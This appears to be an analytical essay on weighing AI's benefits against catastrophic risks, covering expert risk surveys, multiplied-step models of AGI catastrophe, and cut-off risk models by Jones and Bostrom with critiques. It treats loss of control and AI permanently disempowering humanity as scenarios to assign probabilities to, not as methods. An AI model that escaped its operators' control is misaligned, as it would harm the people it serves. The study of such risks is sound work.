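For each risk they knew about, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm started at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

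Under existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Pragmatic precautions reduced that number to five, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. The table shows the average probabilities for some of the most serious risks.

| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
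| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with precautions. The precautions were loosely defined, so experts may have imagined different policies.

Adding these percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about. That chance must be at least 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk, and it would be 85% if there were 18 independent risks of 10% each. Saeri and colleagues think the catastrophes are probably correlated, which would make the chance lower than if they were independent. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

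The study's questions cover only harms, so its results can't give a net figure. The most favorable answer available is "negligible". Someone who thinks AI will prevent ten catastrophes for every one it causes can't report the ten it would prevent.

Subtracting these harms from the economic forecasts would not work either. A $100 billion loss and human extinction are both "catastrophic" on this scale. An extra $11 trillion of output in one year could cover the loss more than a hundred times over, but no amount of output could compensate people for extinction. The harm estimates also cover the whole world up to 2030 and do not assume rapid progress in AI, whereas the $11 trillion is for the United States in 2050 under rapid progress.

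The high percentages partly reflect a low threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Their own experts may also have been unusually worried, because some volunteered and all rated risks in their own areas of expertise.

### The uncertainty of a difference

Suppose someone manages to put both sides in the same unit and scenario. They estimate benefits of 100 and harms of 95, each with a standard deviation of 20. The expected net impact is 5, but its uncertainty depends on how the two sides are correlated. Correlation ranges from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise and fall together. The variance of the net impact is:

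20² + 20² − (2 × correlation × 20 × 20)

If the correlation is zero, the variance is 800 and the standard deviation is about 28. The table also shows results for two other correlations, assuming the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Correlation | Standard deviation of net impact | 90% interval | Probability of net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | −42 to +52 | 43% |
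| 0.8 | 13 | −16 to +26 | 35% |
| −0.5 | 35 | −52 to +62 | 44% |

The estimates of benefits and harms each have a standard deviation of about a fifth of their size. If their errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the net impact is almost six times the net impact, because subtraction cancels most of the benefits and harms but doesn't cancel independent errors in the same way. To reduce the probability of net harm from 43% to 5%, each estimate would need a standard deviation of about 2 instead of 20.

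The central estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering the benefits by 10% changes the expected net impact from +5 to −5. When the benefits and dangers are nearly equal, estimating them separately can show which assumptions determine the sign, but it can't establish the sign unless the estimates are extremely precise.

### Why benefits and harms rise together or move apart

More capable AI can do more good and more damage. The same knowledge of biology could help people design a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether AI turns out to be moderately or highly capable, with an equal chance of each. Benefits are 80 and harms are 75 if it is moderately capable, and 120 and 115 if it is highly capable. The averages are still 100 and 95, and the standard deviations are still 20, but the net impact is +5 in both cases.

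Loss of control has the opposite effect. An AI that stops following its operators' instructions may cause harm while no longer doing the work they wanted. Suppose benefits are 120 and harms 75 if the operators keep control, but benefits are 80 and harms 115 if they lose it. With an equal chance of each, the averages and standard deviations are the same as before, but the net impact is either +45 or −35.

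In the economic forecasts, some harms accompany the benefits and others reduce them. Economists expected rapid progress to bring higher incomes, but also more people out of work and more concentrated wealth. Some respondents thought unrest or existential risk would slow growth.

People's opinions about benefits and harms are a poor guide to this correlation. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that perceived risk and perceived benefit were inversely correlated among both experts and the public. This may be because people find it uncomfortable to see something as both very useful and very dangerous, so they adjust the two judgements to fit each other. If so, their separate estimates could exaggerate how good or bad the net impact is.

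The same study found that perceived benefits affected people's overall valuation of AI more than perceived risks did, and that perceived risks affected experts' valuations less than the public's. This supports estimating benefits and dangers separately, because someone who gives only an overall judgement may be giving the dangers little weight without realising it.

A practical solution is to subtract the estimated harms from the estimated benefits within each scenario, then average the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. This accounts for the correlation between benefits and harms that comes from differences between scenarios, such as how capable AI is and whether people can control it. Any correlation within a scenario still has to be estimated.

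### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Some dangers have no track record, so forecasters break them into steps and multiply the probabilities. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, uses a six-step model that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that AGI would be invented and answered each question as if the earlier steps had happened.

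| Step | Average probability |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI, which does what people intend, is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive to use | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI encounters situations that give it the power to cause great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
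| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying these gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%. The third step excludes people deliberately using AGI to cause a catastrophe, so a full estimate of the harms would have to add that risk.

Bates argued that this calculation ignores how uncertain each step is, and instead picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can fully make up for it because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

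The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is based on a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Very low values affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds (the probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of avoiding one) and converted the result back to a probability.

The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates explained that the averages in the table were also geometric means of odds. Using ordinary means for the six steps would give an overall risk of 9.74% instead of 18.7%. Much of the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% therefore depends on whether the answers are averaged before or after they are multiplied. When Bates removed extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

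Drawing each answer separately also ignores correlations between them. Suppose two steps each have an equal chance of being 10% or 90% likely. If the two probabilities are unrelated, the average probability that both steps happen is 25%. If they are always equal, it is 41%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to such correlations.

Adding steps to a model can also lower or raise its estimate of the risk, depending on whether the steps lead to a catastrophe or to avoiding one. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 50% probability, the risk is 1.6%. If avoiding a catastrophe requires six things to go right, each with the same probability, the risk is 98.4%.

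Dependence also matters when there are several layers of protection. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) uses a model of this kind to argue that, for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. For example, suppose four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and any one is enough to prevent a disaster. The risk of disaster is about 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if the same flaw would defeat all four.

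### When a probability is itself uncertain

Bates claims that "means are misleading" in this kind of calculation. To test this, suppose someone has to make a single decision without knowing whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 39%, and the two are equally likely. In 200 such cases, the 100 with a 1% risk would produce one catastrophe on average, and the 100 with a 39% risk would produce 39. That makes 40 catastrophes in 200 cases, so the probability of catastrophe is 20%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is about 6%, or 7% using odds, and would make the decision look much safer than it is.

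Bates borrowed the method from a paper on why humans have not found alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss determines whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. The mean is misleading here because it is a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely it is that there are any. The AI calculation averages probabilities of the event in question, so their ordinary mean is the event's overall probability.

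The spread does matter when people can learn more before deciding. If research could reveal whether the risk was 1% or 39%, they might go ahead in the first case and stop in the second. Bates is right that this makes the research valuable, and a single figure of 20% would not show why.

Uncertainty about the size of a risk also matters when people take the same risk repeatedly. Two independent 20% risks give a 36% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks are equally likely to be both 1% or both 39%, they still average 20%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 32%.

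The simulated results don't necessarily show how uncertain each respondent was. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* imagines two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks it depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks AI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to make safe, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is easy and a 99% chance if it is hard. Bates's survey would record the same answer for both.

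The choice of average can also change the sign of the expected net impact. Different averages of the same 42 people's answers put the risk of catastrophe at 1.6%, 9.65% and 18.7%. If human-level AI is worth +100 without a catastrophe and −1,000 with one, those risks give expected net impacts of +82, −6 and −106.

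## Weighing growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction

The values of +100 and −1,000 in the last example were arbitrary. Some economists and philosophers have tried to derive such values from how much people care about money and staying alive, so that growth, longer lives and extinction can all go into one calculation. The usual result is a cut-off risk, the highest probability of extinction at which the benefits of advanced AI are still worth the risk.

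### How the cut-off risk works

Economists use the word "utility" for a number that measures how good a person's life is. Set the utility of being dead at zero. Call the utility of life without AI u(old), and the utility of life with AI, if everything goes well, u(new). If AI has a probability p of killing everyone, building it is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × u(new) + p × 0 ≥ u(old)

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

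p* = 1 − u(old) / u(new)

If AI would make life 25% better, the cut-off is 20%. If it would make life twice as good, the cut-off is 50%.

This formula assumes that the only bad outcome is death. Survey questions usually group extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some people might consider worse than death. If u(bad) is the utility of the bad outcome, the cut-off is (u(new) − u(old)) / (u(new) − u(bad)). Suppose u(old) is 6 and u(new) is 10. The cut-off is 40% if the bad outcome is death, which has a utility of 0, but 25% if the bad outcome has a utility of −6.

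### The diminishing value of consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the value Americans put on their own survival, which he takes to be about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. The $10 million figure means that people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

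The next step is to decide how much better life gets as people become richer. An extra $1,000 matters less to a millionaire than to someone who struggles to pay the rent. Economists use a parameter called gamma (γ) to describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as people become richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

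If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the utility formulas are:

- γ = 1 (log utility): u(c) = 6 + ln(c)
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

All three give a utility of 6 today, when c is 1. The table shows what happens as people get richer.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 times as much | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
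| 4 times as much | 7.39 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
| 55 times as much | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| Cut-off risk for 55 times as much | 40% | 14% | 8% |

A 55-fold increase is slightly more than the present gap between the United States and the least developed countries. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the 55-fold increase would justify accepting up to a 40% chance of extinction. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2, quadrupling consumption achieves three quarters of the utility gain possible from any increase in consumption, and the highest acceptable extinction risk for the 55-fold increase falls to 14%.

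Macroeconomists mostly use values of 1 or more, but their evidence comes from people whose incomes vary within an ordinary range. Nobody has observed how much better life would be with 55 times as much to spend, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

### Jones's results for economic growth

In the first of Jones's two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries the same risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

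Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption. The expected loss from using it is the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss starts at 6% of consumption, and using AI is worthwhile until the value of a year of life reaches 10.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
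|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the total risk is 33%, below the 40% cut-off for the same 55-fold gain. At 40%, taking the gamble and refusing it have the same expected utility. At 33%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 6 for refusing.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption. This is more than the 10% gain, so society should not use the AI, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Since nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, the model can't determine whether to go ahead.

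The answer also differs between rich and poor people. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. A 2% annual risk is then as bad for them as losing 5% of their consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk for them but not for the average American.

The second model does not require an estimate of the annual risk. It assumes that AI either kills everyone immediately or succeeds, and calculates the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. Successful AI either raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption unlimited, and it may also halve the death rate. The calculation discounts future utility by 1% a year, after allowing for births.

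| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%. It could raise utility from 6 to 7 at most, which would justify a risk of 14% if life without AI stayed as it is now. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling. After discounting, that growth provides half of the gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk.

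If γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust log utility for very large gains. But it isn't a reason to choose a γ of 2 over 1.5, or to think the ceiling is as low as 7.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a ceiling on utility matters. They model AI that outperforms people in every economically valuable task and takes over important decisions. In their scenarios, it either serves human interests or causes a catastrophe, which may come immediately or much later. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop such AI unless the risk of extinction can be reduced to zero. If utility has no ceiling, the planner may prefer to develop it, but would still pay a lot to reduce the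 risk. Their estimate of the danger leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

### What changes if AI also makes people live longer

Halving the death rate raises the cut-off much more than unlimited wealth does, unless γ is close to 1. This is because a person can become too rich to benefit from more money, but each extra year of life at the same standard of living is worth as much as any other, apart from discounting.

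A simplified calculation shows where the increase comes from. In Jones's second model, each future year counts about 2% less than the year before, half because of discounting and half because of the chance of dying. The future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67 years. If longer lives were the only benefit, the cut-off would be 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to that when γ is 2 or 3.

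Whether human-level AI lowers the death rate could determine whether its expected net impact is positive. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 18% on average. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, that is far above the 4.9% cut-off if AI only makes people richer, but far below the 29% cut-off if AI also halves the death rate.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cut-off. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45% and assumes unlimited consumption. With γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would also live longer and those extra years now carry much more weight.

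The 91.2% depends on letting the population grow. With the same number of births and fewer deaths, more people are alive in every future year. In Jones's second example, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Without discounting, that justifies a risk of up to 50%, but it also doubles the population. If the planet could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. For a planner who counts all those years equally, longer lives would then have no benefit.

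Jones also points out that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and a model that counted it as worse would have lower cut-offs.

### Counting only people who are alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures outcomes in years of life. He considers superintelligence rather than human-level AI, and takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of those who might have been born later does not count.

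People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year. At that rate, average life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The formula is the same as before, with years of life in place of utility:

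p* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of living about 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, which is slightly more than 40. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also give cut-offs for a smaller medical benefit and for improvements in quality of life.

| Life expectancy with superintelligence | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
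|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He also argues that the highest acceptable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be above these cut-offs, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

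The 97% figure comes from valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth about 33 years today. The present 40 years are then worth about 18, so the cut-off falls to 44%. If life with superintelligence is also twice as good, the 33 years count as 65, and the cut-off rises to 72%.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect to live a long time. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom represents this with concave utility, which rises more and more slowly as life gets longer. With his γ of 0.26, based on health research, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so the highest acceptable risk for doubling it is 40%. Adding this to the discounting and better quality of life lowers the cut-off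 for superintelligence from 72% to 61%. His γ is much lower than the values of 2 and 3 above because it applies to years of life instead of consumption.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Comparing building superintelligence now with never building it leaves out the option of building it later, when it may be safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting.

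Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit. Since 81% of them would have survived the launch, the delay would deprive about 2% of people of the benefit, offsetting the reduction in risk.

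The next table shows how the wait changes under the other assumptions, if research still reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The waiting times are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from them.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
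| All future years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% annual discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting usually makes waiting more attractive because most of the extra years of life are in the distant future. It can make waiting less attractive if life after launch would be much better, since an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

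Very fast and very slow safety research both favour short waits. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait without discounting is only 3.9 years, even when the initial risk is 50%. If research reduces the risk by just 1% a year, the best choice at an initial risk of 50% is to launch immediately. A year's wait would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths in that year.

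The best launch date also depends on a person's age. Under the same formula, without discounting and with the risk falling by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone who expects another 60 years should wait until it falls to about 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Giving priority to the worst off therefore makes the best launch date earlier.

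In his more detailed model, the pace of safety research changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it in their research, so he expects rapid progress for a few months, then slower progress. Suppose the risk is 20%, and the deaths during a year's wait are therefore about as bad as 2 percentage points of extra risk. A year of early research that cuts the risk by a twentieth lowers it by only 1 point, while a year of research on the finished system that halves the risk lowers it by 10.

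The best plan in many of his scenarios is therefore to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment and on safety research speeding up as he expects. If competition prevents the pause, people would face the extra risk of fast development without the safety gains that justify it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

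### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

One objection to the simplest model starts from Bostrom's observation that its probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model therefore treats a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan horrifying, but it would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild. The gamble would probably leave nobody, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

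He has replied that the simple model shows only when superintelligence would raise life expectancy, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance. The plan's results would also be very unequal, which may make it worse than the gamble for people who care about equality. The models don't include these reasons for treating the two cases differently. The more detailed versions give lower cut-offs, but still count only how many years existing people can expect to live and how good those years are.

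Another objection is that people might get longer lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the cut-off in the simple model would be 50% instead of 97%. If people had a 25% chance of reaching the full 1,400 years without superintelligence, their expected life without it would be 380 years and the cut-off would be 73%.

Bostrom considers this possibility. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He also models a death rate that falls, as soon as AGI is available, to the level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The best pause then gets longer, but not dramatically with a 3% discount rate, because most of the safety gains come early. However, he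 doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so the main results can't include its expected value.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and ignoring what people want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the whole idea, even at 1%. He also thinks that building superintelligence should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. This seriously weakens the surgery comparison, since surgeons normally get the patient's consent before operating.

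Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This covers only relatives who are already alive. He also says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

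Häggström anticipated that defence and rejects it. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might use it to justify rushing ahead. That is a fair criticism of how the paper could influence people, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Even for someone who takes future generations seriously, the calculation shows that delay harms people alive today.

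### Counting everyone who might ever live

The impersonal view instead counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live. On this view, extinction would destroy a future that could contain far more people than are alive now. Delaying superintelligence would do relatively little harm as long as humanity survives, because new generations replace the people who die.

The choice of goal can change the best launch date by decades. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% risk of causing extinction, research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year until safe superintelligence removes them. If the only goal is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, it is best to launch after about 29 years, when the risk from superintelligence has fallen below 1%. In the person-affecting model without discounting, the best wait is 8 months, and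 the risk at launch is still about 19%. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work on the impersonal view found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

The impersonal view favours patience, but it supports a permanent ban on superintelligence only if humanity's prospects without it are good enough. If humanity had only a 50% chance of a long future without superintelligence, and safe superintelligence would guarantee one, the view would favour building it now over never building it as long as the risk of extinction from building it was below 50%.

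People can also hold a position in between, valuing humanity's long-term future as much as some number of extra years of life for everyone alive. If that future is secure without superintelligence, Bostrom's simple cut-off falls from 97% to 49% when the number is 1,400 years, to 12% at 10,000 years, and to 1.3% at 100,000 years.

A small sacrifice by people alive today could also make a large difference to future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives existing people a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they accepted 10% less, the launch could wait almost 20 years in total, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to about 6%.

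The most basic argument against counting all future people is that someone who never exists can't be harmed or miss out on anything. Another is that helping people who are already suffering seems more urgent than making sure additional happy people are born. Supporters of the impersonal view reply that, on a strict person-affecting view, human extinction would be no loss if everyone alive today had a long and happy life first, which most people would find hard to accept.

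The number of possible future people can also outweigh every other consideration. Häggström recalls Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives, which implies a future worth at least 10 quadrillion lives. Taken literally, the claim would justify enormous sacrifices by people alive today for tiny, unverifiable reductions in risk. Häggström said in 2016 that he was very uneasy about politicians using it to guide policy. He has therefore objected to extreme conclusions from both views.

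Bostrom has also argued that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. But governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over decades or longer. Their behaviour suggests that they give future people some weight, though less than present ones.

### Which assumptions change the cut-off most

The final table changes one assumption at a time. The first six rows use Jones's second model with γ at 2, except where γ itself changes. The others use Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The changes differ in size, so the table doesn't give an exact ranking of the assumptions. In Jones's model, moving close to log utility and halving the death rate each raise the cut-off far more than unlimited consumption does. Less discounting raises it much further if people also live longer. In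 Bostrom's, giving humanity's future a high value produces the lowest cut-off. Making life twice as good barely changes it because 1,400 years of life are already so valuable.

| Model | Change in assumption | Cut-off before | Cut-off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | γ falls from 2 to 1.01 | 4.9% | 35.0% |
| Jones, 10% growth | γ rises from 2 to 3 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth | Consumption becomes unlimited | 4.9% | 7.1% |
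| Jones, 10% growth | AI halves the death rate | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Jones, unlimited consumption | Less discounting, same death rate | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Jones, unlimited consumption | Less discounting, half the death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| Bostrom | Life with superintelligence is twice as good | 97% | 99% |
| Bostrom | Concave utility (γ of 0.26) | 97% | 93% |
| Bostrom | 3% annual discount | 97% | 44% |
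| Bostrom | Superintelligence raises life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400 | 97% | 33% |
| Bostrom | Humanity's future is worth 10,000 years per living person | 97% | 12% |

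## What an average near zero can hide

At the cut-off risk, the expected net impact of advanced AI is zero. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, for example, a 14% chance of extinction cancels out an 86% chance of consuming 55 times as much as Americans do today. Someone who accepted those figures could truthfully report an expected net impact of "about zero". A reader might then think AI will make little difference, even though in this forecast everyone either dies or becomes enormously rich.

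### Three forecasts with the same average

Three hypothetical forecasters measure net impact in the same unit. The first expects the outcome to follow a bell curve. The second expects a likely gain, with an 80% chance of +2 and a 20% chance of −8. The third expects a likely loss, with an 80% chance of −2 and a 20% chance of +8.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Probability of net harm | Expected downside |
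|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| Likely gain | 0 | 4 | +2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Likely loss | 0 | 4 | −2 | 80% | 1.6 |

The likely gain has a mean of (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 8) = 0. The average squared distance from that mean is (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 64) = 16, so the standard deviation is 4. The likely loss reverses the signs of the outcomes, so it has the same mean and standard deviation.

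All three forecasters could therefore write "0 ± 4", where 4 is the standard deviation. Most readers would assume a bell curve and calculate a 90% interval of ±6.6, which is 1.645 standard deviations on each side. For the likely gain, that interval leaves out −8, the only harmful outcome in the forecast. A bell curve would put the probability of −8 or worse at about 2%, but the forecaster put it at 20%. For the likely loss, the same interval leaves out the only good outcome.

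None of the three forecasts implies that AI will have little effect. The likely gain and the likely loss both rule out outcomes between −2 and +2. Even the bell curve gives an 80% chance of an outcome more than one unit from zero.

The expected downside is the average loss, counting every outcome above zero as no loss. It equals the probability of a loss multiplied by the average size of a loss when there is one:

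- Bell curve: 50% × 3.2 = 1.6
- Likely gain: 20% × 8 = 1.6
- Likely loss: 80% × 2 = 1.6

When the mean is zero, the expected upside equals the expected downside, but both could be tiny or enormous. The expected downside shows how much is at stake. The probability of net harm then shows whether that downside comes from a small chance of a large loss or a large chance of a small one.

The expected downside can still make a rare disaster look minor. A 99% chance of +0.4 and a 1% chance of −40 also give a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 4. The expected downside is only 0.4, a quarter of that for the other forecasts, even though an outcome of −40 is five times as bad as −8.

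### A real average near zero

The PT-AI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came close to an average of zero. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy. With codes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", the mean of the group's answers is:

(2 × 0.17) + (1 × 0.24) + (0 × 0.23) + (−1 × 0.17) + (−2 × 0.18) = 0.05

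The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding. If the missing percentage point belongs to "extremely bad", the mean is 0.03 instead of 0.05. Both means are very close to "more or less neutral", but the group gave that answer less than a quarter of the probability. It gave 35% to the two bad answers, including 18% to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire also labelled "existential catastrophe". The standard deviation is about 1.35, and the expected downside of 0.53 is nearly as large as the expected upside of 0.58.

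Someone with no idea what to expect might give each answer 20%, for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The PT-AI average looks much like that, but a mix of optimists and pessimists can produce the same average, so the 43 members may not all have been this unsure.

Müller and Bostrom's summary says experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, based on 31% for all 170 respondents. It doesn't give the mean, which for the same respondents is +0.27, on the good side of neutral. Both figures are correct, but each on its own could leave a reader with a very different impression.

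### How bad the worst outcome has to be

The PT-AI mean is positive only because "extremely bad" counts as −2. If it counted as −w instead, the mean would be 0.41 − 0.18w, which reaches zero when w is about 2.3. Anyone who thinks extinction is slightly worse than the scale assumes would get a negative expected net impact from the same answers.

The next table shows the same calculation for Müller and Bostrom's other groups and for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The other four codes stay the same.

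| Respondents | Mean with "extremely bad" at −2 | Mean at −4 | Mean at −12 | Code that makes the mean zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | +0.05 | −0.31 | −1.75 | −2.3 |
| AGI | +0.21 | −0.27 | −2.19 | −2.9 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | +0.39 | +0.21 | −0.51 | −6.3 |
| TOP100 | +0.51 | +0.35 | −0.29 | −8.4 |
| EETN | +0.67 | +0.55 | +0.07 | −13.2 |

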